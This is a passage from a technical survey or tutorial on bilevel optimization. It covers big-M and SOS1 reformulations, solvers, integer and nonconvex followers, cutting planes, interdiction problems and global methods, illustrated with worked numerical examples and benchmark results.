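The multiplier equations keep the right-hand side at or below −5/11. The first program's previous solution, y = (3, 0), makes the left-hand side 6, so the cut removes it. The first bound rises from −6 to 15/11 ≈ 1.36, much closer to the optimum of 3. The search can then finish after seven linear programs instead of 13.

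The cut does not always improve the bound. In the running example, the first bound stays at 3 because (3, 0) satisfies the cut with λ₂ = 2, λ₄ = 1/3 and the other multipliers at zero.

### Comparing the two approaches

Kleinert and Schmidt tested both approaches on 1,077 linear problems, which they made by dropping the whole-number requirements from published test problems. The largest had several thousand variables and constraints. They left out 353 problems that at least one method solved in under five seconds and 26 that no method solved within an hour. They used CPLEX 12.10 with a strict tolerance of 10⁻⁹ on the 0-1 variables to prevent errors a large M can cause.

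The table gives the results for the remaining 698 problems. A big-M answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the bounds proved by the SOS1 method, and the table does not count that problem as solved by big-M.

| Method | Wrong answers | Solved without the cut | Solved with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 10⁴ | 147 | 411 | |
| M = 10⁵ | 50 | 503 | |
| M = 10⁶ | 29 | 524 | 642 |
| SOS1 | | 421 | 615 |

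Among the problems that all three big-M versions solved, the version with M = 10⁴ was the fastest, which gives users a reason to choose a small M. But M = 10⁴ produced five times as many wrong answers as M = 10⁶, and even M = 10⁶ was too small for at least 29 problems.

Without the cut, big-M with M = 10⁶ was clearly better than SOS1. With the cut, SOS1 was faster than big-M on more than 65% of the 688 problems that at least one of them solved. SOS1 solved 46 problems that big-M did not, but big-M solved 73 that SOS1 did not. On those 73, SOS1 found a solution of the same value but did not prove it optimal.

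If the application provides valid limits on the multipliers, big-M is a good choice, and the smaller the limits the better. Otherwise, SOS1 with the cut is safer and not much slower. If the solver runs out of time with SOS1, it still returns an incumbent and an optimality gap that the user can trust, whereas an M that is too small makes the gap meaningless. The speed ranking may differ for newer solvers, but the risk of a wrong M is the same with any of them.

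The strong-duality reformulation is a third option. Making its products linear, as described earlier for 0-1 leader variables, again requires limits on the multipliers. *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* cites a 2019 study by Zare and co-authors in which this version was faster than the KKT one when the follower had many constraints. Solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can also handle the products directly through spatial branching, which splits the ranges of the variables into smaller pieces.

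### Software

Several modelling packages write the reformulation automatically, so the user only has to state the two players' problems. Dias Garcia, Bodin and Street (2022), in *BilevelJump.jl*, present one for the programming language Julia, called BilevelJuMP. The user marks each variable, constraint and objective as belonging to the upper or lower level and selects a solution mode:

| Mode | What the solver must support | Drawback |
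|---|---|---|
| SOS1 | special ordered sets | linear follower constraints only |
| Indicator | indicator constraints | linear follower constraints only |
| Fortuny-Amat and McCarl | 0-1 variables | user must supply M |
| Product | nonconvex quadratic constraints | needs a small relaxation of each product |
| Strong duality | nonconvex quadratic constraints | products of x and λ remain |
| Complementarity | complementarity constraints | few solvers support them |

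A mixed mode lets the user choose a method for each constraint, such as big-M where the application provides a limit and SOS1 everywhere else. The solvers Cbc, CPLEX, Gurobi, SCIP and Xpress accept SOS1 constraints, but a simpler solver such as GLPK handles only the big-M version.

Dias Garcia and colleagues tried the modes on a small machine-learning problem, in which the leader tunes the settings of a regression model and the follower fits the model to data. Each run had a ten-minute limit. With 1,000 data points and two features, Gurobi solved the big-M version with M = 100 in 12 seconds, with an optimal value of 23.74. In SOS1 mode, without the strong-duality cut, none of the four solvers found a solution with a value better than 323.30.

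Limits on variables can also cause errors in the strong-duality mode. To use this mode with mixed-integer solvers, Dias Garcia and colleagues approximated the products with 0-1 variables and assumed that every variable was between −100 and 100. On an instance with ten data points and five features, all five solvers then returned 0.00, while the SOS1, indicator and big-M modes gave 0.09. Dias Garcia and colleagues warn that they chose these limits arbitrarily and that the results apply only to a toy problem. Running a small instance in two modes is still an easy way to discover such an error.

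Other packages offer similar features. YALMIP, for MATLAB, can pass the problem to an outside solver or use its own branch-and-bound. PAO, for Python, supports the big-M version and nonlinear solvers, and connects to MibS, a solver for followers with whole-number decisions. The bilevel interface in GAMS uses KNITRO and NLPEC, which treat the reformulation as a nonlinear problem, so their answer may be only a local optimum.

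### When the follower's constraints contain products

All these methods require the follower's conditions to be linear apart from complementarity. They remain linear if a leader's variable multiplies a follower's variable in the follower's objective, as a toll does. The multiplier condition then becomes Dᵀλ = d + Qx, where Qx collects the leader's prices. But if the product is in the follower's constraints, the multiplier condition contains products of x and λ, and neither big-M nor SOS1 makes the model linear.

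Hajikazemi and Steinke (2024), in *Solving Bilevel Problems with Products of Upper- and Lower-Level Variables*, give a small example. The leader minimizes |x| and requires y₂ ≤ 1.5, and the follower minimizes y₁ + y₂ subject to

(0.5 + x)y₁ + y₂ ≥ 3,  (1 − x)y₁ + 0.5y₂ ≥ 3,  y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

A global solver for nonconvex quadratic problems finds the optimum, x = 0.1 and y = (2.5, 1.5). Hajikazemi and Steinke also propose a faster method, which replaces the products with linear approximations and adds a growing penalty on the gap between the follower's primal and dual objective values. It reached the same solution when started from x = 0. They have not proved that it always converges.

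## When the follower's decisions are whole numbers

The methods in the last three sections replace a linear follower's problem with conditions on his multipliers. They still work if only the leader has to choose whole numbers, because an integer-programming solver can handle her variables along with the rest of the reformulation. They fail if the follower has to choose whole numbers, such as how many depots to open.

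### Moore and Bard's example

Moore and Bard showed why in 1990 with a small example that Beck and colleagues work through. The leader minimizes −x − 10y and the follower minimizes y, subject to

−25x + 20y ≤ 30,  x + 2y ≤ 10,  2x − y ≤ 15,  2x + 10y ≥ 15.

All four constraints belong to the follower, and x and y must be whole numbers. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if the follower could choose fractions.

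| x | Feasible y | Follower's reply | Leader's value | Reply with fractions | Leader's value with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −21 | 1.3 | −14 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | −22 | 1.1 | −13 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −13 | 0.9 | −12 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −14 | 0.7 | −11 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1 | −15 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 1 | −16 | 0.3 | −9 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | −17 | 0.1 | −8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | −18 | 1 | −18 |

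The optimum is (2, 2), with value −22. The single-level relaxation gives (2, 4), with value −42, but the follower would reply to x = 2 with y = 2. A vertex search can't find the optimum, because (2, 2) lies strictly inside the convex hull of the feasible whole-number points.

If both players may choose fractions, the leader's best point is (8, 1), with value −18. This is worse for her than −22, so it isn't a lower bound on the true optimum. She does better when the follower must choose whole numbers because he has to round up. At x = 2, for example, he would choose 1.1 if he could, but has to choose 2. The error is hard to spot because (8, 1) consists of whole numbers and y = 1 is the follower's reply to x = 8.

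The KKT conditions exclude the true optimum, (2, 2). All four constraints are slack there, so complementarity would make every multiplier zero, but the follower's multiplier equation requires at least one positive multiplier to balance his objective. Strong duality also fails, because at x = 2 the dual of his linear program has an optimal value of 1.1, while his best whole-number reply is 2.

If the follower has both continuous and integer variables, the KKT conditions can still handle the continuous ones. In *A Projection-Based Reformulation and Decomposition Algorithm for Global Optimization*, Yue, Gao and colleagues (2017) list the follower's possible integer choices. For each choice, they write KKT conditions for the linear program that remains and require the follower's actual reply to be at least as good as that program's solution. The list can be extremely long, so their algorithm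 starts with a few choices and adds others as needed.

These conditions should apply only when the whole-number choice is feasible for the follower. In an example from Yue and colleagues, the leader chooses u to be 0 or 1 and maximizes u + v. The follower chooses v to be 0 or 1 and w ≥ 0, and minimizes v + w subject to v ≥ u + w. If u = 1, the follower has to choose v = 1 and w = 0, so the leader gets 2. But the conditions for v = 0 include w ≤ −u, which is impossible when u = 1 because w can't be negative. Imposing them regardless of u would rule out u = 1 and leave the leader with 0.

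### Which pruning rules survive

Branch-and-bound solves an ordinary integer program by dropping the whole-number requirements and splitting on variables that take fractional values. It closes a branch if the relaxed problem is infeasible, its bound is no better than the best solution found so far, or its solution is in whole numbers. Suppose we applied the same method to a bilevel problem, letting both players choose fractions and solving a linear bilevel problem for each branch.

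The rule about bounds would fail, as the value of −18 shows. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya (2024), in *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs*, show that allowing fractions can either lower or raise the leader's objective value. In their first example, the leader minimizes 1000x² + y and the follower minimizes (3y − 2)² + xy. She chooses x = 0, and he replies with y = 2/3 if fractions are allowed and y = 1 if they aren't, so allowing fractions lowers her objective value. Replacing (3y − 2)² with (3y − 1)² changes his replies to 1/3 and 0, so allowing fractions raises it.

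The rule about whole-number solutions fails in another of Moore and Bard's examples. The leader minimizes x + 2y and the follower maximizes y. The only whole-number points that satisfy all the constraints are (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The follower replies to x = 2 with y = 2 and to x = 3 with y = 1, so the optimum is (3, 1), with value 5. If the search branches on y ≤ 1 and imposes this bound on the follower, it finds (2, 1), with value 4. But (2, 1) isn't bilevel-feasible, and closing the branch there would discard the true optimum, which is in the same branch.

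Beck and colleagues say that the rule about infeasible branches still holds. This is true for problems without coupling constraints, the kind that Moore and Bard studied, but the rule can fail when there are coupling constraints. Suppose the follower minimizes y subject to y ≥ 1/2, and the leader requires y ≥ 1. A follower who can choose fractions picks 1/2, which makes the problem infeasible, while one restricted to whole numbers picks 1, which satisfies the leader's constraint.

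The remedy is to drop the whole-number requirements from the single-level relaxation, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This program is a true relaxation of the bilevel problem, so the rules about infeasible branches and bounds are valid again. A whole-number solution closes a branch only if y is also a best reply to x. The drawback is a weak first bound, which is −42 in Moore and Bard's first example.

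Allowing the follower to choose fractions can still be a good heuristic. A common version solves this easier problem, keeps the leader's x and then finds the follower's whole-number reply. In Moore and Bard's first example it returns (8, 1), which is 4 worse than the optimum. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya prove a limit on the heuristic's error in two cases: when the follower minimizes a convex quadratic function over integer variables with no other constraints, and when he solves an integer linear program whose objective is the exact opposite of the leader's. In their tests, the error was much smaller than this limit.

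### When there is no best choice

An integer follower can leave the leader without an optimum even in the optimistic version. In a 2010 example by Köppe and co-authors, the leader minimizes x − y with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The follower chooses the smallest whole number y between 0 and 1 that is at least x. At x = 0 he chooses 0 and her value is 0. For any positive x he chooses 1 and her value is x − 1, so she can get as close to −1 as she likes but never reach it. All variables are bounded and there are no coupling constraints, so the conditions that guarantee an optimum with a linear follower aren't enough with an integer one.

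The jump occurs because a continuous leader variable appears in the constraints of a follower whose decisions are whole numbers. A leader variable that appears in the follower's constraints is called a **linking variable**. Beck and colleagues prove that if the constraint set is bounded and every linking variable is an integer, a feasible problem has an optimum, even if the leader's other variables are continuous. These conditions leave only finitely many follower problems to consider.

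If a linking variable really is continuous, the leader can again settle for a near-optimal choice, such as x = 0.01 in the example, which gives her −0.99. She should keep x above the solver's feasibility tolerance, because otherwise the solver might accept y = 0 as a reply.

The small linear program described earlier for detecting an unbounded follower problem still works with integer variables if the follower's constraints have rational coefficients.

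### Branch-and-cut step by step

Moore and Bard's own branch-and-bound method was not very powerful, in the judgement of Beck and colleagues. DeNegre and Ralphs added cuts in 2009 for problems where all the variables are integers and there are no coupling constraints. Fischetti, Ljubić, Monaci and Sinnl later developed a method for general mixed-integer linear problems. The version in Beck and colleagues' book assumes that the constraint set is bounded and the linking variables are integers. It processes each node of the search tree as follows:

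1. Solve the single-level relaxation without its whole-number requirements, but with the node's branching bounds and cuts. If it is infeasible or its value is no better than the incumbent's, close the node.
2. If a variable that should be an integer is fractional, branch on it or add an ordinary integer-programming cut.
3. Otherwise, fix x and solve the follower's integer program without any bounds that branching placed on his variables. If y is as good for him as his best reply, make (x, y) the incumbent and close the node.
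4. If he could do better, find the leader's best bilevel-feasible point with the same values of the linking variables. If it beats the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent.
5. If branching has fixed every linking variable, close the node. If not, add a cut that removes (x, y) but no bilevel-feasible point in this part of the tree, and return to step 1.

Step 3 leaves out the branching bounds because the follower doesn't have to obey them. This avoids the error with (2, 1) above. Step 4 solves another integer program to break ties in the leader's favor and enforce any coupling constraints. Without coupling constraints, the reply from step 3 already gives a bilevel-feasible point, though a different best reply might be better for the leader.

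In Moore and Bard's first example, the first linear program gives (2, 4). The follower would choose y = 2 instead, so step 4 immediately finds the optimum, (2, 2). The rest of the search proves that nothing is better. Branching alone, which splits x into ranges such as x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, takes 21 nodes. With DeNegre and Ralphs's cuts, the search takes 9 nodes and 8 cuts.

### DeNegre and Ralphs's cuts

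These cuts require every variable and coefficient to be an integer. Take a vertex that isn't bilevel-feasible and add up the constraints that are tight there. At (2, 4), these are −25x + 20y ≤ 30 and x + 2y ≤ 10, which add up to

−24x + 22y ≤ 40.

The expression −24x + 22y equals 40 only at (2, 4), because every other feasible point leaves at least one of the two constraints slack. At the other feasible whole-number points it is a smaller integer, so the inequality −24x + 22y ≤ 39 removes (2, 4) and keeps the rest.

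The strength of the cut depends on how the constraints are written. Dividing the first constraint by 5 gives −5x + 4y ≤ 6, and the sum becomes −4x + 6y ≤ 16, which simplifies to −2x + 3y ≤ 8. Lowering the right-hand side to 7 gives a cut that removes more of the fractional points.

Even this stronger cut removes only one whole-number point, so the search may have to reject (x, 4), (x, 3) and so on separately, although solving the follower's problem once shows that none of them is a best reply to x. If the leader's linking variables are all 0 or 1, a **no-good cut** can exclude all points with the same leader decision at once by requiring at least one of these variables to change. This is safe after step 4, which has found the best point for that decision.

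Some cuts are valid in only part of the tree. At a node with x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 2, the same construction at (5, 2) gives x + y ≤ 6. Elsewhere in the tree this cut would remove the bilevel-feasible points (6, 1), (7, 1) and (8, 1), so the solver has to drop it when it leaves that branch.

### Intersection cuts

Beck and colleagues count intersection cuts among the most powerful available for these problems. These cuts use a **bilevel-free set**, a convex region with no bilevel-feasible point in its interior. Each possible reply ŷ gives one such set, made up of all the points (x, y) where ŷ is feasible for the follower and strictly better for him than y. None of these points can be bilevel-feasible, since the follower would switch to ŷ.

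In Moore and Bard's first example, ŷ = 2 is feasible whenever x is between 0.4 and 6. The bilevel-free set is then the vertical strip above y = 2 between x = 0.4 and x = 6. Two edges of the feasible region lead down from the point (2, 4), which is inside the strip, and leave the strip at (0.4, 2) and (6, 2). The line through these two points gives the cut y ≤ 2. It removes the triangle between the two edges, which contains no bilevel-feasible point above its base.

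This cut removes (2, 4), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (4, 3). The linear program's new solution is (6, 2), with value −26, but the follower would reply to x = 6 with y = 1. The strip for ŷ = 1 runs from x = 2.5 to x = 8, above y = 1. The edges from (6, 2) leave the strip at (2.5, 2) and (8, 1), which gives the cut 2x + 11y ≤ 27. The next solution is (2.5, 2), on the edge of the strip, so the strip can't produce another cut there and the search has to branch.

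A wider strip avoids this. When the follower's constraints have integer coefficients and all the variables in them are integers, any reply that violates a constraint violates it by at least 1. The set can therefore allow ŷ to violate each constraint by up to 1 and still have no bilevel-feasible point in its interior. For ŷ = 1, the wider strip runs from x = 2 to x = 8.5. The edges now leave it at (2, 2) and (8, 1), and the cut is

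x + 6y ≤ 14.

The next linear program gives (2, 2), which is bilevel-feasible and therefore optimal. Two intersection cuts have solved the problem without any branching.

Other bilevel-free sets use a change in the follower's decision instead of a fixed reply. For instance, if lowering y by 1 improves the follower's objective, a point where he can still lower y by 1 is not bilevel-feasible. Wang and Xu used such sets for branching in 2017. Different sets remove different regions from the search, so a solver can benefit from using several kinds.

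### Adding the follower's replies one at a time

Another exact method builds up a list of the follower's replies. Lozano and Smith published it in 2017, and *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (Lagos and Matsypura, 2026) extends it to problems with uncertainty. For each listed reply ŷ, the model requires that either x makes ŷ infeasible or y is at least as good for the follower as ŷ. Extra 0-1 variables express this choice. If the list contained every possible reply, the model would be equivalent to the bilevel problem but could be exponentially large. The method therefore starts with an empty list and adds the follower's actual reply whenever the model's solution isn't bilevel-feasible.

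Moore and Bard's first example takes three rounds:

| Replies on the list | Model's solution | Leader's value | Follower's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 4) | −42 | 2 |
| 2 | (6, 2) | −26 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | (2, 2) | −22 | 2 |

In the second round, y can exceed 2 only if x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 7, because ŷ = 2 is infeasible for those values of x. In the third round, y can exceed 1 only if x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 9. Each round gives a valid lower bound, and the search ends when the model's y is a best reply. An ordinary integer-programming solver can handle every round, but each new reply makes the model larger.

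### Interdiction problems

In an interdiction problem, the leader tries to hurt the follower as much as possible, usually by taking away things he could use. She might block roads to lengthen a smuggler's shortest route, or reduce the capacity of pipes in a network. The leader's and follower's objectives are opposites, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the problem are the same. Interdiction problems can be as hard as general bilevel problems with an integer follower, but their structure allows more specialized methods.

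Beck and colleagues set an exercise, taken from Caprara and co-authors, in which the follower packs a knapsack with a weight limit of 4 and the leader has a budget of 2 for removing items.

| Item | Value to the follower | Weight | Leader's cost to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Let xᵢ = 1 if she removes item i, and let θ be the value that he achieves. If he had planned to pack certain items, he could still pack the ones she didn't remove. Each possible packing therefore gives a lower bound on θ that is linear in x. The method alternates between a master problem, in which the leader minimizes θ subject to the bounds found so far, and the follower's knapsack problem:

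1. With no bounds except θ ≥ 0, suppose the leader removes nothing. The follower packs item 1, worth 4, which gives the bound θ ≥ 4(1 − x₁).
2. The leader removes item 1 and expects θ = 0. The follower packs item 3, worth 3, which gives θ ≥ 3(1 − x₃).
3. The leader can't afford to remove both items 1 and 3. Her best choice is still to remove item 1, now with θ = 3. The follower can get exactly 3, so this is optimal.

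The master problem gives a lower bound on the leader's optimum, and the follower's reply to any x gives an upper bound. The method stops when the two bounds meet. Beck and colleagues compare the method to Benders decomposition, a standard way to split a large integer program into a master problem and subproblems. A solver can add the bounds within a single branch-and-bound tree to avoid solving the master problem from scratch each time.

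The method also works when a partial plan might be useless to the follower, for example when the leader blocks one road on his route. In the model, he can then still use a removed item i but incurs a penalty Mᵢ. Fischetti and co-authors proved that the penalty is large enough if it exceeds both the item's value and the difference between the highest and lowest objective values that the bounds on his variables allow.

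In the knapsack example, that rule requires a penalty above 10, although a penalty equal to the item's own value is enough. The size of the penalty affects how fast the master problem solves. If the leader could remove fractions of items, the two bounds above would give θ ≥ 1.2. With a penalty of 11, they would become θ ≥ 4 − 11x₁ and θ ≥ 3 − 11x₃, and the leader could reduce θ to 0.

Problems with a linear follower are easier still. If the follower maximizes flow through a network with whole-number capacities and the leader removes links, a penalty of 1 per unit of flow on removed links is enough, because an extra unit of capacity adds at most one unit to the maximum flow. Replacing the follower's linear program with its dual then turns the whole problem into a single mixed-integer program.

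### Solvers and test problems

Beck and colleagues say general-purpose solvers for these problems are still at an early stage, and recommend two, both of which use branch-and-cut. MibS is open-source and well documented. The solver by Fischetti, Ljubić, Monaci and Sinnl is available as a compiled program, with a license file on request.

The same book recommends trying both solvers on BOBILib, a large library of test problems with integer variables. The library also defines a standard file format for bilevel problems. Performance depends heavily on a problem's structure, so library problems that resemble the user's own are a good place to start. The best settings for cuts and branching also vary from one problem to another, so it is worth trying several.

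Lagos and Matsypura tested their 2026 algorithm on problems where the leader decides before some uncertainty is resolved and the follower responds afterwards. They compared the algorithm with an earlier value-function method on knapsack problems and a model for planning wildfire fuel removal, using the same time and memory limits. Their algorithm closed the optimality gap on small and moderately sized problems. On the largest ones it returned tight bounds, while the earlier method returned none.

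## When the follower's problem is nonconvex

A follower with continuous variables can be as hard to predict as one who chooses whole numbers. If his objective has several local minima, his first-order conditions hold at each of them and at the local maxima between them, so all these points are feasible in the KKT reformulation. If a constraint qualification holds, the reformulation also includes every best reply, so its global optimum is a lower bound on the leader's true optimum. However, the follower may never choose the point that gives this bound. According to Ye, people often used the first-order conditions for nonconvex followers anyway, especially in the early years of the field.

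### Mirrlees's example

The economist James Mirrlees studied contracts between an employer and a worker whose effort she cannot observe. She sets a wage for each level of output, and he then decides how hard to work. The classical way to solve this problem replaces the worker's decision with its first-order condition. Mirrlees constructed a small problem on which that fails, and Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, explain why. The leader minimizes (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², and the follower minimizes

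f(x,y) = −x·exp(−(y + 1)²) − exp(−(y − 1)²).

For positive x, the follower's objective has two valleys, one near y = −1 that is about x deep and one near y = 1 that is about 1 deep. He chooses the deeper one, so his reply is near 1 when x is below 1 and near −1 when x is above 1. At x = 1 the valleys are equally deep, and he is indifferent between y = 0.9575 and y = −0.9575. The leader wants (x, y) = (2, 1), but at x = 2 the follower replies near y = −1. Her best choice is x = 1, if he breaks the tie in her favor.

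Setting the derivative of f with respect to y to zero and solving for x gives

x = exp(4y)·(1 − y)/(1 + y).

For any x between about 0.35 and 2.90, this equation has three solutions in y, two local minima and the local maximum between them. The leader's best point on the curve is not bilevel-feasible.

| Point (x, y) | Leader's value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9575) | 1.002 | the true optimum |
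| (1.99, 0.895) | 0.011 | optimum under the first-order condition |
| (1.99, −0.980) | 3.92 | the follower's actual reply to x = 1.99 |

With a convex follower, the KKT reformulation can have false local optima in addition to the true optimum. In this example, the true optimum at (1, 0.9575) is not even a stationary point of the reformulation, because moving right along the curve from there lowers the leader's objective at a rate of about 2. A solver that starts at the true optimum will therefore leave it.

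Bai and colleagues point out that the first-order condition and the best reply agree as long as x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding these two constraints makes (1, 0.9575) optimal again. Bai and colleagues also give general conditions under which such a one-sided restriction works. Using it requires knowing where the reply jumps and which side to stay on, so it is more useful for analysing a candidate solution than for finding one.

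### What the jump does to the leader's objective

Although both players' objectives are smooth, the follower's reply jumps from 0.9575 to −0.9575 as x passes 1, and the leader's value jumps from 1.002 to 4.83. The pessimistic version therefore has no optimum, as in the earlier example where the follower minimizes −xy.

The follower's best value, φ(x), is continuous at x = 1 because the two valleys have the same depth there. It has a kink at that point, where its slope changes from about −0.02 to about −1. In general, φ is continuous if f is continuous and the follower's feasible set is closed, bounded and independent of x. This makes φ a better basis for a global method than the follower's reply, which can jump.

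### How badly a smooth problem can behave

Much worse than a single jump is possible, as Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) show in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*. Take almost any function h(x) and ask whether some bilevel problem gives the leader exactly the value h(x) at each x. They prove that an unconstrained problem with infinitely differentiable objectives can do this if h meets two conditions:

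- It is **lower semicontinuous**, which means that its value at a point is never above the limit of its values nearby. It may drop at a single point but not rise there.
- Its domain, the set of x at which it is finite, is closed.

The construction gives the follower three variables. Every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function, by a theorem of Whitney. So there is a smooth p(x,y₁) that is zero exactly when y₁ ≥ h(x), and a smooth q(x) that is zero exactly on the domain of h. The leader minimizes y₁, and the follower minimizes

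p(x,y₁)² + (q(x)y₂)² + (1 − y₂y₃)².

Where h is finite, the follower can make all three terms zero with any y₁ ≥ h(x), and in the optimistic version he picks y₁ = h(x). Where h is infinite, q(x) is not zero, and he can bring the last two terms as close to zero as he likes by shrinking y₂ and setting y₃ = 1/y₂. But he can never make both zero, so he has no best reply and the leader cannot use that x.

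The choices for h include Weierstrass's function, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere, and a function that is discontinuous at every rational number. A gradient-based method has no slope to follow in such a problem.

Restricting both objectives to polynomials rules out these examples but not jumps. The leader's value h can then be any **semi-algebraic** function, meaning one whose graph can be described by a finite number of polynomial equations and inequalities, such as a step function or |x|. If the follower's variables lie in a bounded box, h can be any semi-algebraic function that is lower semicontinuous and bounded on every bounded set, but no others.

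Convexity alone gives little protection. In a small case of Bolte and colleagues' construction, the leader minimizes xwz and the follower minimizes

(1 − xz)² − xw, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

For every x, the follower's objective is a convex polynomial in w and z. If x is positive, he chooses w = 1 and z = 1/x, so the leader's value is 1. If x is negative, he chooses w = 0, so her value is 0, and it is also 0 at x = 0. Her objective is therefore a step function of x, even though the KKT conditions describe his replies exactly.

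Strong convexity does rule this out. It requires the curvature of f in y to stay above some fixed positive number in every direction, whereas in the step example the curvature is zero in w and only 2x² in z. If f is smooth and strongly convex in y and the follower has no constraints, the follower's reply is unique and changes smoothly with x. If the leader's objective is also smooth, it stays smooth after the reply is substituted in.

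Bolte and colleagues also prove the hardness result mentioned earlier, that polynomial bilevel problems are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The result holds even when the polynomials have degree five and the follower's feasible set is a bounded box. In the proof, the leader picks a number from a given interval by choosing its binary digits, and the follower looks for a subset of given integers that adds up to that number. The leader wins if no such subset exists. Terms such as (t(1 − t))² in the follower's objective penalize any choice strictly between 0 and 1.

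### Cuts from the follower's replies

A global method has to rule out the wrong valleys. As in Lozano and Smith's method for whole-number followers, each known reply ŷ adds the constraint

f(x,y) ≤ f(x,ŷ)

at each x where ŷ is feasible. Mitsos, Lemonidis and Barton, in *Global Solution of Bilevel Programs with Nonconvex Functions*, built an algorithm on this inequality. It solves the optimistic version to two tolerances: ε_F for the leader's objective and ε_f for the follower's. Without the optional branching, it works roughly as follows:

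1. Solve the single-level relaxation with all the cuts so far, using a global solver. Its value is a lower bound on the leader's optimum.
2. Fix the resulting x and solve the follower's problem globally. This gives a reply ŷ and the value φ(x).
3. Keep x fixed and minimize F over the feasible y with f(x,y) ≤ φ(x) + ε_f. If there is a solution that beats the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent.
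4. Stop if the incumbent is within ε_F of the lower bound. Otherwise, add the cut for ŷ and return to step 1.

On Mirrlees's example, with x between 0 and 3 and y between −2 and 2, three rounds are enough to reduce the gap to about 0.001. The table applies to a follower who optimizes exactly.

| Round | Solution of step 1 | Lower bound | Follower's reply | Leader's actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
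| 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | −0.980 | 3.92 |
| 2 | (1.0003, 0.973) | 1.0002 | −0.9575 | 4.83 |
| 3 | (0.9998, 0.973) | 1.0011 | 0.9575 | 1.0022 |

The first cut already brings x from 2 down to almost 1. The second moves it to the correct side of the jump.

With ε_f = 0.001, the search would have stopped in round 2, because y = 0.973 gives the follower an objective value within 0.001 of the optimum at x = 1.0003. A follower who optimizes exactly would instead choose y = −0.9575, giving the leader an objective value of 4.83. Near a jump in the follower's best response, even a small tolerance in the follower's problem can therefore cause a large error in the leader's objective.

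The method needs continuous functions and closed, bounded sets for both players' variables. The follower's equality constraints must not contain x, and the follower's problem must satisfy a regularity condition weaker than the Mangasarian-Fromovitz one. Some condition of this kind is necessary because a cut achieves little if a slight change in x makes ŷ infeasible. Under mild assumptions, the algorithm ends after finitely many steps with a guaranteed solution. Step 1 takes the most computation. It is a nonconvex problem that gains a constraint in every round and needs a global solver each time.

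Mitsos (2006) showed in a doctoral thesis, *Man-Portable Power Generation Devices*, that earlier proposals for solving bilevel problems globally relied on overly strong assumptions and are not generally valid when the follower's problem is nonconvex.

### Branch-and-sandwich

Global solvers for ordinary problems use spatial branching, which splits the variables' ranges into boxes. As with whole-number followers, imposing such splits on the follower can create false solutions. Kleniati and Adjiman (2012), in *Branch-and-Sandwich*, illustrate this with a problem that has no leader variable at all. The leader wants y to be small, and the follower minimizes

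f(y) = 16y⁴ + 2y³ − 8y² − 1.5y + 0.5, with −1 ≤ y ≤ 1.

The follower's best reply is y = 0.5, where f = −1. The point y = −0.5, where f = 0, is only a local minimum. If a solver splits the range of y at 0 and treats each half as a separate bilevel problem, the left half gives y = −0.5, which the leader prefers. But the follower can choose from the whole range and would pick y = 0.5, so y = −0.5 is not bilevel-feasible.

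Kleniati and Adjiman's method splits both players' ranges but keeps track of which boxes cover the same values of x. For each box it computes two pairs of bounds, one on φ and one on the leader's objective:

1. For a lower bound on φ, minimize a convex function that lies below f over the whole box, in x as well as y.
2. For an upper bound on φ, find the largest value of f at any point of the box that satisfies the follower's KKT conditions. His best reply within the box is one of these points, so its value cannot be higher.
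3. For a lower bound on the leader's objective, minimize F over the relaxation with the KKT conditions and the constraint that f is at most the best upper bound on φ for those values of x.
4. For an incumbent, fix x at the solution of step 3 and bound the follower's best value from below over all the boxes that contain this x. Then minimize F over the replies whose value for him is within ε_f of that bound.

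In the example, the KKT conditions hold at −0.5, at about −0.094 and at 0.5, where f is 0, 0.57 and −1. Before any split, the upper bound on φ is therefore 0.57, and the leader's lower bound is −0.5. Splitting at 0 leaves 0.5 as the only KKT point in the right half, which lowers the upper bound on φ to −1. The follower may choose from either half, so this bound also applies on the left, where f never falls below 0. The left half therefore has no solution, and the right half gives the correct answer, 0.5.

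A box that cannot contain a better solution for the leader can still contain the follower's best reply to some x. The method then stops searching that box for the leader's optimum but keeps it to compute bounds on φ. It deletes the box only when the follower's lower bound there exceeds the best upper bound on φ for the same values of x, or when the box is no longer needed to bound φ for any other box.

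Step 1 has to include x because the follower's best value at one x doesn't determine the best value at another. In another of Kleniati and Adjiman's examples, the follower minimizes x²y + sin y with y between 1 and 6. The minimum is 1.84 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 0.

The method assumes closed, bounded ranges for the variables, twice continuously differentiable functions and a constraint qualification for the follower at every x. If the constraint qualification fails, the method can wrongly classify a solvable problem as infeasible in step 3. Steps 2 and 3 also need a global solver or a valid relaxation, since a local optimum would not be a valid bound. The method permits equality constraints in the follower's problem that depend on x, and the bounding problems do not grow as the search proceeds. Kleniati and Adjiman prove that it finds a solution within the tolerances ε_F and ε_f after finitely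 many steps.

They solved 34 problems from the literature. Their illustrative examples have at most one variable per player, which is a fair indication of the scale. Halving the range of each of ten variables once already gives 1,024 boxes. A later open-source implementation, *BASBL*, improves several steps and has its own library of test problems, BASBLib.

### Following the leader's gradient

Global methods are impractical for problems with thousands or millions of variables, which are common in machine learning. In these problems, the follower typically trains a model on one set of data, and the leader chooses settings that make the trained model do well on another set. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, list learning rates and the number of layers among these settings, and call the automatic search for a network's design a prime example of a bilevel problem.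 Another use is meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn new tasks quickly. Most methods for such problems take gradient steps.

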